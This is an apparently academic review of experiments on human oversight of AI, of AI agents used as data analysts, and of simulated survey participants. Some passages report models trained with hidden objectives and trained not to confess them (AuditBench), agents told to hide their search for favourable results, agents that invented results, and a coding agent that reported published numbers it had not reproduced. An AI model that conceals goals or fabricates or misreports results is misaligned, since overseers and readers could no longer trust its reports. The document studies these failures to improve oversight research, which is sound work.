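Experiments on human oversight can score teams as right or wrong, because researchers can give people work containing known errors and count how many they find. In a many-analyst study, by contrast, nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers can measure only how far the teams disagree.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding forms of oversight: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Most experiments measure error detection or joint performance.

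### Why the team is the unit

In a hospital, a radiologist may correct an AI's report on one patient, a senior colleague may audit a sample of reports, and a safety officer may watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy. Whether an error reaches a patient depends on their skills, their tools and how they divide the work. An experiment on separate individuals would not show the effect of dividing the work. Three people who each check a whole report may all overlook the same mistake, but if each checks only one part, they may miss a contradiction between the parts. To study such effects, researchers randomly assign whole teams to conditions and give each team one score.

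The score requires ground truth, which means the researchers must know which errors the work contains. Without it, they can't tell whether a team that reports no problems missed errors or had none to find. Researchers can insert an error (a planted error) or use a real one that they have found and kept secret (a known error). Planting lets them choose the number and severity of the errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Known errors are realistic, but the same work may contain others that the researchers missed, so someone has to check whether an unexpected report is a false alarm or a real error.

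### The AI replication games

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events in 2024, they randomly sorted 288 researchers into 103 teams, usually of three, and then randomly assigned the teams to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's lead. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds up). All twelve papers used in the project contained errors that the organisers had found in earlier work but not made public.

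The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper or look at the data and code, though they could ask ChatGPT for a summary. They uploaded the files and had ChatGPT run the analysis. If that failed, they could run ChatGPT's code on their own computers, making only small changes such as to file paths. The organisers trusted the teams to follow these rules.

| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
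|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable. After adjusting for factors such as the event and team members' seniority, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that human-only teams were 59 percentage points more likely than AI-led teams to reproduce the results (confidence interval 41 to 77), and 2 points more likely than AI-assisted teams (confidence interval −11 to 14).

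The evidence that AI assistance reduced the detection of major errors is weaker than the abstract suggests. The p-value is 0.006 for the adjusted difference but 0.049 for the unadjusted difference in averages. The main analysis compares three conditions on seven outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction for these 21 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0024, which neither p-value meets. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata also found far more major errors than any other group, so the human-only teams' advantage may depend on a few papers or on who uses Stata.

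Another measure in the study counts only the errors the organisers knew about beforehand. On average, teams missed 85% of them. The regression results imply that human-only teams found about 22% of the known errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. The 4-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −5 to 14). The low detection rate in every condition is a larger problem for oversight than the gap, since these were trained researchers who knew they were looking for errors.

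The organisers preregistered their analyses in May 2024, after running the first of the seven events as a pilot in February. They could therefore have adapted the plan to what they saw in the pilot. They also changed the procedure afterwards, giving teams screenshots of the results to reproduce, mainly to help the AI-led teams. These issues matter little for the very large gap in reproduction rates, but they could matter for a result with a p-value near 0.05.

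Like a megastudy, the games had common tasks and outcomes and random assignment, but they had only three conditions, all chosen by the organisers. They were not a many-analyst study either, because the teams checked a published analysis instead of choosing their own.

### How many observations a team provides

The experiment had 288 participants, but for comparing conditions its sample size is 103. All members of a team share one result, so a team of three provides one observation. More generally, if people work in groups of *m* and the outcomes of people in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

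number of people / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

When teammates share a single score, ρ is 1 and the formula gives the number of teams. If 105 people in teams of three each had their own score and teammates' scores correlated at 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 66 independent people. The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula.

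With 35 teams per condition, even useful improvements are hard to detect. Suppose each team has about a 50% chance of finding a serious error. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then √(2 × 0.25 / 35) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 33 points, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. If a new tool raised detection from 50% to 65%, the result would be significant only about a quarter of the time. Teams of ten instead of three might find more errors, but they would not make the comparison much more precise. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 teams per condition, which is nearly 1,200 people per condition in teams of three.

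Giving each team more errors to find is cheaper than recruiting more teams, but the gain in precision is limited because some teams are better than others. Suppose teams' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 35 teams per condition and ten errors per team, an experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points. Even with unlimited errors per team, it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 10 points. In the replication games, the standard error for known errors was 4.8 points, so that experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points.

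A study can also have many AI outputs but too few human overseers. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an AI system produced complete economics studies. When the system worked without supervision, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure. This fell to 16 of 100 when fixed code handled the data and estimation and people had to approve the research question, the method and publication. Because the code and the human approval were introduced together, this comparison cannot separate their effects, although 80 further runs suggest that each contributes. The researchers did not measure differences among the people who gave approval. More runs would make the failure rates more precise, but they would not show whether other reviewers would stop as many bad studies.

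### What later AI systems can do

The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their 37% success rate is out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, which run and repair code without human help, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93% of the tasks and got every task right in 78% of the papers. Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62% of the tasks and got every task right in 36% of the papers. As in the replication games, researchers had already reproduced nearly all of the results themselves, but the two studies used different papers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

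Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the available data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to report the published number instead of saying that the result could not be reproduced. The sample is small, but the failure is relevant to oversight because reviewers normally see the claim they are checking.

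Reproducing a result is different from noticing that it is wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These rates are above the 22% for human-only teams in the replication games, but those teams were looking for real mistakes in code and data, which may be much harder to find. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging almost everything.

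### Whether people improve on the AI

An overseer who catches some errors can still make the overall result worse by rejecting correct work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to overstate true performance (the winner's curse).

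The average combines very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 SD when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 SD when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong about it.

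If so, oversight becomes harder as AI improves. The replication games don't fit that pattern neatly. Human-only teams did much better than AI-led ones, so under that pattern AI assistance should have helped, but it had no clear benefit. The rules for AI-led teams may have made the AI look weaker than it was, and with 35 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

The same researchers updated their results in October 2026 with studies of generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 SD) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35 SD). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different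 parts of a task, but the studies differed in many other ways, so an experiment would be needed to show that dividing the work helps. The researchers checked the agents' work on a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

These averages also count all mistakes equally. A reviewer who rejects five correct answers and stops one fatal error lowers accuracy but may be well worth having.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

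Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they form their own view. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can judge such answers on subjects they don't know. In its second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

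After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but this did not improve their accuracy (73%, compared with 74% without the list). Another ten people, who worked without AI, were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people this is a weak comparison, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the AI's. If so, three reviewers who have all seen the same wrong answer may be little more likely to catch the error than one.

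In an earlier study with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis, participants who saw both arguments did better when the model was wrong.

A different remedy is to keep the judgments separate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

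0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

The procedure is then right 83% of the time, more often than either the AI or a person alone. Berger and colleagues simulated it using about 41,800 existing human judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

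But the procedure did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, lowering accuracy by 11.9 points, although it raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right. People who had answered correctly on their own and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person in the independent procedure rejected the wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI probably mislead many people too.

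The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The losses would outweigh the gains if accepting a wrong AI answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one (0.77 × 10.4 / (0.23 × 11.9) = 2.9). In cancer screening or the control of a dangerous AI system, the ratio of these harms could be much higher. The comparison also favours the independent procedure because that procedure used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with advice worked alone. An experiment with real teams could give both procedures the same amount of human time.

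### Searching for a planted objective

People overseeing an AI system may also have to uncover what it has learned to pursue. In a 2025 auditing exercise, a handful of teams searched a language model for an objective that researchers had planted in it. If one team finds the objective, detection is possible with that team's tools and skills. But a handful of teams is too few to estimate how often such searches succeed. If three out of four teams succeeded, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. If the successful teams also had better access to the model, nobody could tell whether they succeeded because of that access or because of their skill.

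All the teams searched the same model, so the exercise also can't show how much the result depends on the objective and on how the researchers planted it. To study this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and training a model not to confess could make the search harder still. But an AI agent carried out these searches, so the results don't show how well human teams would do.

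### An oversight megastudy

A megastudy could compare several review procedures on the same work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises existing experiments for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, so the material should resemble what reviewers handle at work. For example, reviewers could check data analyses written by AI agents, including the code and conclusions. Most of the errors should be real agent mistakes confirmed by experts, but researchers should also plant errors of important types that rarely occur.

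| Procedure | What the team does | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | Reads the AI's work, then approves it or flags an error | Serves as the control condition |
| Judgment first | Records its own answer before it sees the AI's | May reduce confirmation bias |
| Independent judgments | One person works separately from the AI, and a second settles disagreements | More accurate on average in existing data, but worse when the AI is wrong |
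| Divided review | Each member checks a different part | Separate studies suggest that dividing the work helps |
| Arguments for both sides | Reads an AI's case for and against approval | Seemed to help people when the AI was wrong |
| AI reviewer | Checks a list of errors suspected by another AI | AI systems find many planted errors |

The organisers could invite other teams to propose more procedures, as in the democracy megastudy. They would randomly assign teams to procedures, with both expert and lay teams in each, and give every team the same total working time.

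Measuring confidence or speed would be a poor substitute for counting errors. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often very confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

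The study would also have to score false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs contained an error, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms. More than four in five of their objections would be mistaken, and a company might soon stop listening to the reviewers.

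False alarms should be counted per correct piece of work, because their share of all objections can rise even when there are fewer of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a 2026 benchmark, tested AI reviewers on unaltered scientific papers. It reports that, for one model, a more structured prompt cut the number of objections from 131 to 69 and the number of false ones from 12 to 9, but the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. A panel that doesn't know which procedure a team used should judge any objection that isn't on the list of known errors.

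Suppose each team reviews 20 analyses, half of them with one error, and teams vary as much as in the earlier example. With 200 teams in the control condition and 100 in each of the other five, the study could reliably detect a 7-point improvement in error detection. That would take 700 teams, about seven times as many as the replication games had. If half the teams were experts and half were laypeople, a procedure's benefit would have to differ between the two groups by about 15 points for the study to reliably detect the difference. Reviewers may be more alert when half the work is faulty than when errors are rare. The organisers could test this by giving some teams mostly correct work, but those teams would have to review many more analyses to see the same number of errors.

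## AI agents as analysts and simulated participants

Many-team projects are expensive because they need so many people. The 164 finance teams in Menkveld's study put in about 27 years of work in total, and an oversight experiment with 700 teams of three would need 2,100 reviewers. Researchers have begun to use language models in place of human analysts and participants. AI analysts are agents that carry out a whole data analysis on their own, and simulated participants are language models prompted to answer as a human participant would.

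### Thousands of AI analysts

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed estimand. The datasets were the football data on red cards, an American election survey with questions about television news, and a randomised trial of AI coding assistance run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The hypothesis for the coding trial was that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer.

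The analysts ran on four language models, and each analyst received one of five personas, which are instructions that give an agent a role or attitude. The neutral persona contained no opinion. The sceptical persona described the hypothesis as probably false, and the optimistic persona described it as probably true. Two confirmation-seeking personas instructed the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger version also instructed it to hide this search from readers.

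Each agent wrote and ran its own code. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected the run if, for example, the agent had invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed. The auditor rejected 23% of runs by neutral analysts and 57% of runs by strongly confirmation-seeking analysts. The auditor and some of the analysts used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those analysts had the lowest rejection rate, perhaps because they did better work or because the auditor missed errors it would also have made.

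Strongly confirmation-seeking analysts concluded that the data supported the hypothesis more often than sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the television hypothesis and 66 points for the coding trial. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Sceptical and optimistic analysts differed only modestly, so the instruction to search for support mattered much more than an opinion about the hypothesis.

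The largest gap surprisingly came from a randomised trial, where most analytic choices should matter less. One possible explanation is that a yes-or-no verdict can flip when the estimate hardly changes. Suppose three analysts all estimate that tasks took 20% longer with AI. The first gets a standard error of 10 percentage points and a p-value of 0.046, and so calls the hypothesis supported. The second handles differences between programmers differently and gets a standard error of 11 points and a p-value of 0.069, which is not significant. The third gets the same standard error as the second but uses a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. That halves the p-value to 0.035, which is significant. The confirmation-seeking prompts recommended one-sided tests.

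A company and its critics could give AI analysts different instructions and use the same trial to support opposite headlines about whether AI slows programmers down. The share of AI analysts that support a claim about AI's effects on people therefore means little unless readers know the instructions. The spread of slowdowns estimated by analysts with neutral instructions would be more informative.

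### Agents with an opinion

Agents can also reach biased conclusions without being told to look for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied four disputed questions, including whether coffee is good for health and whether social media harms teenagers. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

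One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, which human teams had tested in the project led by Breznau. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs reported more positive effects than agents with anti-immigration beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. (The human teams' attitudes explained little of the total variation in that project, but groups can differ on average even when most of the variation is within them.) Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. About 40% of the gap between the agents remained.

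Most of the reports looked sound. An AI reviewer built on another company's model passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and 78% of a sample of 40 received a pass from a majority of human experts. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass from any one of them is not strong evidence of quality.

Opinions alone had mattered less in the study by Bertran and colleagues. A likely reason is that Miao's agents had to search more. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they tried more models. For example, two agents found almost the same negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

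### Peer review and imitation

The human finance teams agreed more closely after reading reviews and one another's best papers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated this procedure with 150 AI agents, which tested six similar hypotheses on ten years of trading in a large American investment fund. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because a rising share price increases the dollar value of the same number of shares. The choice between these two measures explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates.

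After other AI agents reviewed their work in writing, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something. The spread of estimates barely changed, because the agents did not revise towards a common answer. Each agent then saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but largely because they imitated those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches. Agreement among agents that have seen one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

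### Why many runs are not many analysts

Human analysts differ in their training, their field and the methods they trust, whereas runs of one language model differ mainly by chance. In the finance experiment, Gao and Xiao ran 100 agents on Anthropic's Sonnet model and 50 on its Opus model. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% measured market efficiency by how well one price change predicts the next, while every Opus agent compared price movements over shorter and longer periods. As a result, 58% of all agents used the first method. With 50 Sonnet agents and 100 Opus agents, only about 29% would have used it, so the majority method depended on how many agents the researchers ran on each model.

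More runs also add little precision. Suppose the typical results of different models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and runs of the same model vary around its typical result by another 3 points. With four models and *n* runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(3²/4 + 3²/(4 × *n*))

This is 2.1 points with one run per model, 1.6 with ten, and 1.5 with a thousand. Reducing it further would require more models that differ from the first four.

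A tendency shared by every model doesn't show up in the spread of their results. All 150 finance agents fitted a trend over time, although 58% of the human teams used a method based on relative changes. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. Even so, a reader who saw only the agents' results would not learn that most human experts preferred another approach.

### Running hundreds of analyses and reporting one

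Each run in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 30 runs would cost about $50. If only one in ten defensible analyses supports a claim and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 supports it is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). Runs of the same model are correlated, which lowers this chance, but a researcher can raise it again by changing the model or the persona. The researcher can then publish a favourable report, with working code and sensible reasons for every choice, and delete the other 29. Rerunning the code will not reveal this selective reporting, because it will reproduce the published result. Preregistration does not prevent it when the data already exist, because the researcher can run the agents first and then register the favourable analysis.

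Low costs also help readers check whether a published result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at least as high as the published one, and analyses with a result at least as low

If 60 of 4,000 AI analyses (1.5%) give a result at least as high as the published one, m is twice that share, or 0.03. For the immigration question, the researchers spent about $100 to collect 4,392 AI analyses that passed review. If the human teams' analyses had been typical of these, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

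Miao and colleagues regard the excess of extreme results as consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried, and such an analysis can look extreme even if nobody selected it for its result. The m-value measures how far a result lies from the results AI agents would get, so its usefulness depends on the range of methods the agents try.

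Gao and Xiao avoid repeated sampling by dividing the work among four agents. One lists the possible analysis choices for a published study, the second rejects invalid ones, the third runs the remaining combinations, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten observational studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. They counted a combination as supporting the published conclusion if the effect kept its direction and remained significant. For one study's first outcome, 78% of the combinations did so, but for two other studies none did. The sample is too small to show how common fragile conclusions are, and only half of the studies were chosen at random.

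### Forecasting average effects

Simulated participants might replace some of the data that AI analysts still need from real people. A researcher can prompt a language model to answer as many different people, show the treatment to some of these simulated people, and compare the groups' average answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 this way to predict 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

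Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If every prediction were twice the real effect, for example, the correlation would be perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its correlations were also lower for 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though comparable to those of pooled experts.

A simpler method is to give a model a study's plan and ask it to predict the effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used registered plans for studies whose results became public after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers, and half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect, a baseline that human experts failed to beat in the gym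 megastudy. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and for five of the six models these ranges contained between 75% and 83%.

Vivalt could score only results that matched a question drawn from the study's plan, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Forecasts may therefore be less accurate for vaguely described experiments.

An error of 0.053 SD is small compared with the 0.36 SD effect of Kalla's open conversation, but larger than the effect of any algorithm in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where the estimated reductions in polarisation ranged from 0.011 to 0.044 SD. A forecast could have led the organisers to expect small effects, but might not have identified the best algorithm.

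Forecasts also seem less accurate about how effects vary. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but their method did worse on topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

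### Digital twins and individual people

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about one person and answers new questions in that person's place. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues call this a mega-study, but it combined separate studies rather than testing many treatments on one outcome.

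They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
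| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. The twins' average answers were off by 0.35 SD, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

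*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why a model's predictions can be accurate even when it has little information about individuals. Suppose people rate their willingness to follow medical advice from an AI, and the average is 60 out of 100. One person answers 70 and another 50. A model that predicts 60 for both is off by only 10 points for each, but its predictions don't show which of them is more willing.

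Ahn and colleagues reanalysed four datasets, including the digital-twin studies, and separated these two abilities. On 133 questions from the twin studies, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's, so they reflected fairly well which questions get high or low answers. But the twins' predictions explained only 4.4% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average. Across the four datasets, this figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

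Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison favours the average, because computing the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher who wants to avoid a survey doesn't have. But it shows that a good accuracy score is no evidence that a twin resembles the person it models.

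When participants in one dataset answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variance in how they differed from the average was stable, so people's answers are at least partly predictable. Other models did no better than GPT-4.1 in the digital twin studies. Further training on people's answers made the twins' answers almost as varied as human ones, but made the twins worse at predicting who would give which answer.

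Studying who is most easily persuaded requires accurate predictions for individuals, though measuring average persuasion does not. Individual accuracy also limits how much twins can reduce the number of real participants a study needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies how to use model predictions alongside human data rather than in place of it. In one such method, researchers simulate a large group, recruit a smaller group of real people, and use the real answers to correct the predictions. The correction removes the predictions' bias, but the method reduces the number of real participants needed by at most the squared correlation between predicted and real answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at most 4%. Researchers can achieve a far larger reduction by asking people for their opinion before the treatment.

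### When the treatment is AI itself

Simulated participants are least trustworthy when the question is how AI influences people, because one language model then stands in for the person another is trying to influence. Peng and colleagues found that twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their human counterparts and saw targeted online advertising as less intrusive. This bias would cancel out if twins rated AI too favourably by the same amount in the treatment and control groups, but if they also accepted an AI's arguments more readily than people do, it would become part of the measured effect. Twins captured differences between people somewhat better on questions about technology than on other questions, but this does not correct a bias in their average answers.

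*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants. The models could not reproduce people's initial positions, changed their beliefs more often than people did but in smaller steps, and failed to predict which comments people would rank as most convincing. If the same model writes a message and simulates its reader, the model's criteria for a good argument affect both, so the experiment may show only that the message meets those criteria.

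Simulated users may also try harder than real ones. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people and got very different results, partly because the real participants settled for output that was good enough. A simulated participant also won't lose interest in a nine-minute chatbot conversation or leave early unless the researcher programs it to.

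The problem is more direct in studies of trust and oversight. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer perfectly when questions had right answers. A twin that can answer a question correctly will reject an AI's mistake that would fool the person it simulates. If the twin and the AI make the same error, the twin will accept a mistake that the person might have caught. A simulated study of 700 review teams would therefore provide useful information about how well one AI checks another, but it would not measure human oversight.

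Past accuracy is only limited evidence that a simulation will be accurate in a new study. In the twin studies, digital twins strongly preferred the default option in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the famous result was in their training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a practice it calls "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers compare simulated and human answers on some studies and then rely on simulation elsewhere. A model that predicts reactions to older chatbots may not predict reactions to a new one that persuades in a different way.

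### Safeguards

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form for studies that use AI agents as participants, most of which would also suit studies that use them as analysts. Before collecting data, researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, settings such as temperature, and how they will handle refusals or unusable answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried, and report every version they had registered.

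Vaccaro illustrates the need for this with anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of an experiment on language models, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented the effect as robust.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration is hardly worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily search for the result they want. Vaccaro also accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about earlier trials. An independent organisation could reduce that risk by running the agents itself and publishing every result.

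Fixing the estimand would prevent disagreements like the one between dollars and shares, but it is not enough on its own. Every analyst in the study by Bertran and colleagues had a fixed estimand, and the gap between opposing beliefs persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed one too. Researchers also need to specify the statistical test and the rules for excluding data.

Simulated participants need regular checks against new human data, including data on treatments that the simulation did not favor. Suppose a language model ranks 200 proposed warnings against AI persuasion. If researchers test only its top 20 on people, they will not learn whether it ranked some effective warnings too low. They could instead test the top 15 and five chosen at random from the rest. If the random five worked about as well on average as the top 15, there would be little reason to trust the ranking, although a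 comparison with so few random warnings could detect only a large difference.

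## Where results vary most, and what measuring it costs

Experiments on people are expensive, whichever of the four research designs is used. The best way to spend the money depends partly on whether results vary most between populations, experimental designs or analyses.

### Comparing the three kinds of heterogeneity

Holzmeister and colleagues collected 86 estimates of heterogeneity from projects that varied one ingredient of a study and held the others fixed. They express heterogeneity as a factor, H:

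H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of a typical single study in the project, and H is how many times larger that standard error becomes when it allows for heterogeneity. If H is 1, the results vary only by chance. If H is 2, a confidence interval that allows for heterogeneity is twice as wide as the published one.

| What varied | Evidence | Median H | Range of H | Median τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
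| Population | 70 estimates from 13 papers | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 | 0.06 SD |
| Design | 11 estimates from 2 papers | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 | 0.23 SD |
| Analysis | 5 estimates from 3 papers | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 | No common scale |

The medians suggest that repeating an experiment elsewhere changes the result much less than redesigning it or reanalysing the data. But H rises with sample size as well as with τ. If τ is 0.1 SD, H is 1.2 in a project with 100 people per group and 2.4 in one with 1,000. Comparing τ directly avoids this problem, and still shows about four times as much variation across designs as across populations.

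The evidence on designs and analyses is limited. Ten of the 11 design estimates come from one project, which tested five hypotheses twice. The highest estimate for analyses, 12.69, comes from the red-card study and falls to 2.72 without two results whose sampling variances were outliers. That change alone lowers the median for analyses from 4.08 to 2.72.

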